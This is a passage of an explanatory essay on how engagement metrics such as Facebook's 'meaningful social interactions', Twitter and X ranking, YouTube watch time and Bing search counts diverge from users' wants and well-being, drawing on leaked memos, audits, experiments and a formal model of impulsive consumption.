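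Who comments and shares also affects whether such a formula rewards quarrels. In Germano and colleagues' model, people with more extreme political views are more likely to like and share what they read, and the ranking then shows those items to everyone else. Giving likes and shares more weight therefore raises engagement, misinformation and polarisation. If moderates are just as likely to share as extremists, the higher weight still raises engagement but reduces misinformation and polarisation, because most people are near the middle. The same 30 points could therefore do little harm to a conversation about recipes but a lot to one about an election.

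### What publishers and parties did

The last step was adversarial Goodhart, as people who depended on the feed learned what scored well. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about this. BuzzFeed's list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its pieces on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that the new ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions", and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

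Peretti had an interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook researcher who looked into it that November found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. The correlation doesn't show that negative comments led to more clicks, since a controversial story can attract both.

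Political parties also complained to Facebook's researchers about the change, according to an internal report from April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

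Parties have a motive to blame a platform for their own negativity, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output. But the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and those in several countries gave much the same account.

### The angry reaction

Facebook had added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking counted each of them as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces what happened to these weights.

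| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a message in which an employee asked early on whether the weight would give the feed more controversial posts than agreeable ones. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, although this made Facebook show similar content more often.

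By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. From July, staff circulated proposals to count each of several types of reaction as one like or not at all. A plan to do this worldwide fell through at the last minute because managers were wary of treating one emotion differently from another. The idea came up again later that year and failed again.

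Further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, and in 2020 Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero. Public relations also played a part. In a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". After the change, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were just as active on Facebook as before, so the extra weight had apparently not been increasing engagement over the previous three years.

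The angry reaction was still only a small part of the formula. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post singled out anger when all five new reactions had the higher weight. The number of reactions supports this objection. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes a week. At five points each, anger would have contributed about 2 billion points and love 55 billion. Angry reactions mattered on the posts that attracted them, but comments could matter more even there. The jibe in the invented example drops only from 1,010 points to 910 without its angry reactions.

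Until the autumn of 2020, a comment containing only a full stop could count as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

### Which repairs Facebook made

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Facebook later tested reducing the role of downstream MSI for civic and health content. Early tests showed that this also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020.

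That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with several more proposals, including one to extend the change to other content. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues afterwards. She reported that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is her summary of the meeting, not a transcript, and the word "material" seems to leave open a launch that reduced MSI slightly.

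Taken at face value, Zuckerberg's condition meant that fixes to MSI would be judged partly by their effect on MSI. The proposal was meant to stop rewarding interactions that were not meaningful. If it worked, the count of "meaningful" interactions would probably fall, and a large enough fall would be a reason not to launch it. A fix could therefore be harder to approve if it removed more bad interactions.

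Another safeguard could halve the score of any post the software classified as harmful. This failed for some posts because scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news became less visible over the following years compared with posts from retailers, sports leagues and similar organizations.

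### Facebook's defence

*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a spokesperson's statement to Fox Business in response to the Journal's report: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The spokesperson said the change was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends. According to the spokesperson, research showed that such engagement was better for people's well-being than the alternative, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change" because ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before launch.

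The point about history is right, because a change made in 2018 cannot explain a trend that began decades earlier. But Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded angry posts and that publishers and political parties were responding. This could be true even in a country that was already divided, and existing division might make the effect worse by supplying more people ready to argue.

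Backstrom's defence is closer to what the memos describe. He said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has an integrity team to find and reduce the damage. He fairly describes how a company should handle an imperfect proxy, but in this case the team found the damage, proposed a remedy and could not get it launched broadly.

### Evidence from outside the company

Leaked memos record what employees found and recommended, but they cannot establish what Facebook would have been like without the change. Haugen and the journalists chose which documents to disclose, and the set that Cameron and colleagues published omits two notes from the internal series explaining the metric. Many of the employees who wrote the memos were arguing for a proposal, so they had reason to stress the problem it would solve.

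The most direct outside evidence on news comes from Shaw (2025), *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, which uses Meta's data on the links people saw and shared. Among 35 large American outlets, shares of the less reliable ones rose by roughly a fifth after the update, and shares of the more reliable ones fell by about as much. Visits to the outlets' websites showed no such shift, which suggests that the cause was on Facebook rather than a general change in taste. Users also became more likely to share the news they saw when it matched their politics. The effect is harder to attribute because Facebook introduced a second update at the same time, meant to favour trusted news sources. Shaw argues that the second update mainly affected fringe sites outside the sample. It was also meant to have the opposite effect.

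Germano and colleagues looked for effects on people's politics. In Italy they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with those who did not, before and after January 2018. The share who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points more in the first group, from an average of 36%. The gap appeared from the third month. Italy's election that spring could have contributed, but leaving out the months before it does not shrink the estimate. A bigger limitation is that the survey did not cover Facebook use, so internet use is only a proxy for it. American surveys did cover Facebook use, and in them Facebook users moved towards "very liberal" or "very conservative" by about 7 points relative to users of other social media. That estimate rests on three surveys before the change and three after, and it falls to about 4 points in one version of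 the analysis.

In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. In the first year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than a forecast from the earlier trend. The share rose because non-political posts declined, while the number of political posts barely changed. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the ranking filtered out dull non-political posts. But they measured what pages published, not what the feed displayed, so their data fit better with pages posting less non-political material once it stopped reaching people.

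*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of Democratic parties' posts by the first half of 2019. But the shift came towards the end of 2018, many months after Facebook announced the change, which weakens the case that the change caused it. One of the researchers told Engadget, in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, that they could not establish the cause without the algorithm itself.

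Experiments during the 2020 election seem to provide contrary evidence. Meta and outside academics gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. The chronological feed showed them more content from moderate friends, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023), but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes. Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, responded that there was "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation.

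These experiments were randomised, so they isolate cause better than the survey comparisons do. But they compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, not MSI with the formula it replaced, and they ran in a single autumn, when the angry reaction already had zero weight in the ranking. They also changed the feed only for individual users, while publishers and parties kept writing for the ranked feed that everyone else saw. If MSI did harm by changing what publishers and parties wrote, users with a chronological feed would have read the same altered posts.

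### Which goal did the metric part from?

Facebook had wanted to improve users' well-being and reverse the fall in engagement, and MSI helped with the second goal much more than the first. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the "free fall" in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz describes a November 2019 note that lists gains in likes, comments, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed, but Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, but the reports don't show whether this happened.

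The evidence on well-being is thinner and mostly unfavourable. Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. According to one memo, people considered content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant ones, so the part of the change that favoured friends may have worked as promised. The weight on comments and reshares caused the trouble. Neither finding measures well-being itself, and Facebook seems to have had no long-term measure of it to compare with the daily count of users. The metric had probably diverged from users' well-being within months of launch, though nobody can say by how much.

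Angrier politics was neither the users' goal nor Facebook's. A user might enjoy more conversation with friends, and Facebook might gain more comments, while political parties in Poland turned nastier. The feedback loop kept producing this by-product because posts that caused it scored well.

Even as a way to raise engagement, MSI did not work everywhere or for long. By April 2018 it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had put 11 countries on a mixture of MSI and recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to Facebook. The team considered ranking for public content a better strategy, although a year earlier Zuckerberg had offered users less public content for the sake of their well-being.

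## How far do clicks, time and conversions part from what users want?

Facebook's documents don't show how far its metric differed from what users wanted, but outside researchers have tried to measure such gaps by asking users directly. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. A platform that ranks by clicks or minutes relies on revealed preferences. If users say they don't want many of the posts it shows them, the metric probably doesn't match what they want, although people's answers can mislead too.

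### What Twitter's ranking chose

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological list reflects the user's own choice of whom to follow, so comparing the two lists shows what the ranking added.

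Users then judged both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported what the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to an out-group (people on the other political side).

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
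|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to an out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation here measures how much ratings typically vary among tweets in the chronological feed. If the ratings were normally distributed, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a ranked tweet seemed angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time. By the same conversion, users would prefer a ranked tweet to a chronological one about 52% of the time, and a ranked political tweet about 45% of the time.

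Twitter's ranking was slightly better than chronological order at choosing tweets people wanted, but worse at choosing political tweets they wanted. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues had expected that the pressure to keep users would lead the ranking to favour tweets that left readers happier and less angry. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

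#### Ranking by what users said they wanted

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger and partisanship, and readers felt happier.

The improvement had a drawback, because the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. It did no better than Twitter's ranking at improving readers' opinions of their opponents.

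The researchers first broke ties between tweets with the same score at random. When they instead chose the tweet without hostility to an out-group, this greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side. A real platform could also choose from far more than the twenty tweets in this pool. Half of those twenty came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from the other side.

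The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and authors learn to write what ranks well. Both effects make the two feeds more alike, so the audit may understate the ranking's long-run influence. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

### Later studies of X

X's owners have changed its ranking many times since the audit, but later studies still find that it promotes provocative posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American users said they valued with the posts that X amplified for them. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the users completed a survey covering 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and the researchers scored posts on the same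 scale. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

Replies help explain this. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes the researchers describing a feedback loop in which users reply to posts they object to and the ranking system shows them more such posts in response. The loop was stronger among Democrats. In X's August 2026 weights, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, so arguing with a post can affect the feed more than liking one.

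*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of X that used 1,120 accounts run by AI agents in the weeks after the November 2024 election. Each agent had a fixed persona with a political outlook and browsed both the ranked and the chronological feed. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked feed, an increase of 39%. Polarising posts increased by 32%, from 14% to about 18.5%. The increase in toxic posts was 80% for left-leaning personas and not detectable for right-leaning ones. The audit measured what X displayed, but because it used AI agents, it could not determine whether human users would have wanted to see those posts.

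The best evidence on well-being comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. The estimate makes a well-being gain of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. However, a feed is a small part of most people's lives, so a general measure of well-being could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

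### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People can engage with posts they don't want because they react before thinking. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

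In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and goes through a series of items such as posts or videos. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average benefit of an item while the user is still interested.
- $W$ is the benefit the user could get by doing something else.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
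- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without stopping to decide. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A session starts with items the user wants, on average $1/(1-q)$ of them, each worth $\bar v - W$ more than the alternative. The reflective self is then done, but the user leaves only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and brings no benefit. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

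$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as $E[S]$ is not negative. If it is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the site at all and both are zero.

Moreishness raises the value of the first formula and lowers the value of the second. Suppose $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

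| Moreishness ($p$) | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Anything beyond the last row makes the user quit. The design with the longest sessions therefore leaves the user no better off than staying away. The platform sees only rising engagement until the user suddenly leaves.

Engagement can also rise because the content got better. If $p$ stays at zero and $q$ rises to 0.875, sessions grow to eight items and the net benefit rises to 8. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish this from the row where eight items bring a benefit of 2.

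Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial content, the engaging content must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If interest lasts longer ($q$ rises to 0.9) but each item gives less ($\bar v$ falls to 1.3), sessions double from five items to ten while the net benefit falls from 5 to 3, without the impulsive self playing any part.

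#### When more engagement is good for users

Moreish content can also be good content. Suppose the benefit per item rises with $p$, with $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$. Engagement and net benefit then grow together until $p$ reaches 0.5, where sessions last six items and the net benefit is 6. Beyond that point, net benefit falls as engagement rises.

The model also has a condition under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless, which is that no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$ and $\bar v$ always stays within $\beta$ of some value $v_0$, the user loses at most

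$$2\beta\,E[T_S] + \frac{\alpha (v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $E[T_S]$ is the session length at the point that is best for the user. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$, $v_0 = 2$ and a best session of five items, the loss is at most about 0.73, compared with a possible benefit of around 5.

The platform in this model wants only to benefit its users, but it misjudges what they want because it infers this from what they do. A conflict between profit and users' interests could widen the gap between the metrics and what users want, but the gap can arise without one. The harm is limited in the model because the reflective self decides whether to visit and stays away if visits aren't worth it. This limit depends on people correctly predicting how long they will stay.

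### How much time would people rather not spend?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this protection with about 2,000 Americans with Android phones. They gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The tool cut these participants' use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, even though nobody paid them to use less and someone with no self-control problem would have had little reason to set a limit.

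The researchers paid other participants to cut back for about three weeks. They kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. Participants were also only partly aware of their self-control problems. People who underestimate how long they will stay may keep visiting a site even when the visits leave them worse off.

Allcott and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to these results, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure depends more on the model's assumptions than the 16% does, because no participant was observed without self-control problems. The 16% could understate unwanted use, because limits are imperfect and people may set them too generously.

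The share of time lost can also differ from the share of benefit lost. In the example above, with $q = 0.8$ and $\bar v = 2$, if 31% of the items in an average session are unwanted, the session has about 7.2 items, of which 2.2 are unwanted. The net benefit falls from 5 to 2.8, a loss of 45%, because the unwanted items take time from better activities and provide no benefit. The loss could be larger or smaller under other assumptions.

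### Searches and bookings

People usually use a search engine to find something and leave, so more activity can be a sign that it is working badly. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Searches per user went up by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

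A company that judged changes by searches or short-term revenue would have launched the bug. Kohavi and colleagues show why by splitting the count into two parts:

$$\text{searches per user} = \text{sessions per user} \times \text{searches per session}$$

When a search engine's results get worse, the number of searches can rise at first. Suppose someone uses Bing for ten sessions a month and needs two searches each time, or 20 in total. If worse results mean she needs 2.2 searches each time, the total rises to 22. If she later loses patience and comes only 8.5 times a month, the total falls to 18.7. Users did lose patience when Bing made its results worse on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend raising the number of sessions per user, since people tend to return to a search engine that helps them.

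A visitor's goal is easier to observe on a travel site, because many people come to book a room. In *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) compared 23 pairs of prediction models at the travel company Booking.com. For each pair, they measured how much better one model predicted on stored data and how much it changed a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book, in a live test. The correlation between the two was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. They found no sign that better predictions helped the business, although 23 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

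Four things could weaken the link. A model may already have delivered most of the value it can, or the improved version may differ from the old one for only a few visitors. Unusually accurate predictions can also unsettle people. The fourth explanation, and the closest to drift, is that a model can increase clicks while reducing bookings. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was already viewing. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare, but booked less because they had so many similar options.

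The Bing bug and the hotel model both raised activity by making a task harder to finish. More clicks are a bad sign when each click is another attempt at the same task, but they may well be a good sign on a video site, where many people go to pass the time.

### The case for trusting engagement

The evidence so far is compatible with engagement usually being a fairly good guide to what users want. Twitter's users slightly preferred the tweets its ranking chose, even though the ranking did not use their stated preferences. Allcott and colleagues' estimate implies that about two-thirds of social media use would remain if users had no self-control problems. The platform experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that short-term gains rarely turn into long-term losses, although they mostly judged this by whether users stayed.

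Ranking also only partly explains why poor content gets attention. In research described in PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, posts linking to the least reliable news sites got about 7% more engagement than posts by the same user linking to reliable ones. The pattern also appeared on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. People's choices seem to produce some of the gap, and a ranking based on those choices can enlarge it.

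Making feeds less divisive doesn't always please users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They tested five alternative feeds, including some that raised posts that appeal to both political sides or added reliable news. Taken together, the new feeds slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't change.

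Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often. The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. After the election, users of the less toxic feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

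Both experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed, and Bluesky's users lean left. The difference in enjoyment may come from the details of each feed, and it is a reason not to assume that a less divisive feed is what users want.

### Survey answers are proxies too

A defender of engagement metrics can object that stated preferences are no better a guide to what users want. People may give answers that make them look thoughtful, and someone who says she wants foreign news may be happier with football. Respondents also get tired, and Milli and colleagues asked theirs about roughly twenty tweets in a row. If a platform ranked posts by survey scores, authors would learn what gets a good score, just as they learned what gets clicks.

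In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) show how much users' apparent preferences depend on the way researchers ask about them. In a survey, Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight posts and were told to react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they would like to see similar content in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more while scrolling.

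The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but had given that kind of content at most one coin. Of 38 people who otherwise qualified, 34 met this definition. This threshold was easy to meet, since an even split of ten coins among eight posts would give each 1.25. The one-minute timer also encouraged impulsive reactions, while the coins encouraged reflection. The design is good at bringing out a difference between people's impulsive and reflective choices, but it can't show how often it arises in ordinary use.

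Kim and colleagues excluded the four people without a gap and analysed interviews with 20 of the others. Each participant chose an imaginary young user and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers hoped this would make participants less tempted to look good, but it also meant they were judging what someone else should see. Their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed even less than random feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. The mix of political viewpoints was similar to that in the engagement feed. This differs from Milli and colleagues' result, possibly because people choose more balanced news for an imaginary stranger than for themselves.

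Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task as a company trying to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. Their stated preference was probably sincere, but a ranking based on the posts they chose would not have satisfied it.

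The objection is therefore sound, but it applies less to Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Setting a limit is an action with consequences, so it reveals a preference as much as scrolling does. The experiment is strong evidence that stated and revealed preferences don't differ only because people give polite answers to surveys. Clicks tend to give too much weight to impulse and surveys to aspiration, so a platform has better reason to trust both when they agree. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest testing for agreement by checking whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer.

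### How large is the gap for each metric?

| Metric | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's engagement ranking, all tweets | Whether users wanted such tweets | 0.06 standard deviations better than chronological order |
| Twitter's engagement ranking, political tweets | Whether users wanted such tweets | 0.18 standard deviations worse |
| Time on social media | Estimated time without self-control problems | About 31% of use is excess |
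| Searches per user | Quality of search results | Up more than 10% when results became very poor |
| Accuracy of Booking.com's models | Business metrics such as bookings | No clear relationship |

The figures are in different units, so we can't tell which metric is worst. The Bing figure comes from a single severe bug, so it shows that the metric can point the wrong way, but not how often. For tweets overall, the average gap is small and favours the ranking, but for political tweets the gap is larger and goes against it. A platform that checked only the overall average would conclude that its users were getting what they wanted.

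There is no comparable figure for conversions. Booking.com's results cover how a model's predictions relate to bookings, but don't show whether guests were glad they had booked. Paying for a room takes more thought than clicking on a post, so bookings probably reflect what users want more closely than clicks do. But a site can raise bookings by making a room look scarcer or cheaper than it is. It would need to check cancellations, complaints and later ratings to find out how often guests regretted their choice.

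## What do firms do when they see the drift?

A metric that has drifted can stay in use because nobody has noticed the gap, or because people noticed and left it alone. The second case says much more about whose goal the platform pursues. The correction test looks at what happens once someone has evidence that a metric has parted from its intended goal, and it asks:

- Who noticed the gap?
- Who has the authority to change the metric?
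- What would the change cost?
- If the firm makes the change, does it last?

On the platform with three videos, executives wanted viewers to be glad they had watched, but launch reviews were based on minutes watched, so C came first. Suppose an analyst now shows the executives the ratings. If they switch to ratings and accept lower revenue, minutes were only a tool for their stated goal. If they keep minutes because longer viewing sells more advertising, their actual goal is revenue. Or perhaps every manager would prefer ratings, but nobody proposes the switch because each fears being the one whose numbers fall. Minutes then remain the metric because of the reporting system, even though no manager particularly wants more of them.

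A firm's response to drift is weak evidence of whose goal the tuning serves when the fix also makes money. If tuning for viewers' ratings earned more than tuning for minutes watched, an executive who cared only about viewers and one who cared only about profit would make the same change. The response is better evidence when the fix would cost the firm money, whether the firm makes it or refuses.

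### YouTube: from views to minutes to stars

When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendation system in early 2011, his team valued views above everything else. Engineers had trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views had surged. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, based on an interview with Goodrow, says the team then saw users hopping quickly from video to video. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it, and that click still counted as a view.

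In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leadership to argue that the goal should be watch time, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from a book by the investor John Doerr. YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012, and views fell about 20% in a day. Video makers called to complain, including one who had quit his job to make misleading videos and now expected to need a job again. But the number of people visiting the site did not fall, and watch time rose. That October YouTube extended the change to its search results.

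The loss of views was frightening, but YouTube expected to gain from the switch to watch time. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), it argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that longer viewing creates more opportunities for revenue. Goodrow likewise told Business Insider that the switch was better for users and for advertising. The switch would therefore have made sense whether the company cared about its users or its advertising revenue.

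Minutes watched soon became a target in their own right. Efrati, in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, reports that in the autumn of 2012 the chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his lieutenants set a goal of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. Users were then watching about 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, so the goal required more than sevenfold growth. Google (2017) announced that YouTube had reached it. MediaPost, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, argues that making people angry turned out to be the way to reach the goal. Its examples, which include videos that called victims of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors", show that such videos spread, but they are too few to show how much the target contributed.

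Goodrow later described a milder version of the problem. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post on YouTube's blog, he admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore added a metric called valued watchtime. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their watch time only if they give it four or five. Most people never fill in the survey, so a model predicts what they would have answered, and engineers hold back some real answers to check the predictions.

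This metric could put the right video first in the invented example. Suppose 90% of A's viewers and 20% of C's would give the video they watched four or five stars, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long. A then averages 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 valued minutes each time the platform shows it, and C averages 1.08 × 0.2 ≈ 0.22. But length still counts, so C would overtake A again if slightly more than half of C's viewers rated it that highly.

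Valued watchtime is therefore a closer proxy, but YouTube has found gaps in it too. Goodrow notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube overrides the satisfaction score in such cases. People assess the quality of information in a sample of videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the software demotes videos the model classes as "borderline". After YouTube began doing this in 2019, Americans' watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. Goodrow gives a commercial reason here too, saying that many advertisers avoid these videos.

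Views have not returned as the main metric, so the 2012 correction lasted. It is less clear how far satisfaction has replaced watch time. The Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy non-profit, contends that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers. In 2026, YouTube's tuning agents had access to both watch time and survey answers, so the company seems to have added a measure of satisfaction without dropping watch time.

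### Google: fewer advertisements

Showing more advertisements usually raises revenue in a short A/B test, but users can later learn to ignore them, which researchers call ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising group measured this effect.

They showed one group of users a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, while another group saw the normal ones. Then they showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the first group had learned. To track the learning as it happened, they also drew a new group each day from users who normally saw the ordinary ads, and showed it the changed ads for that day only. The new group and the long-running group saw the same ads that day, so a difference between them reflected long exposure.

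The willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. In an invented example, extra ads raise revenue by 10% at once, but users' willingness to click gradually falls by 15%. After $t$ days, revenue compared with its old level is

$$R(t) = 1.10\,\bigl(0.85 + 0.15\,e^{-t/60}\bigr)$$

| Time since the change | Willingness to click | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
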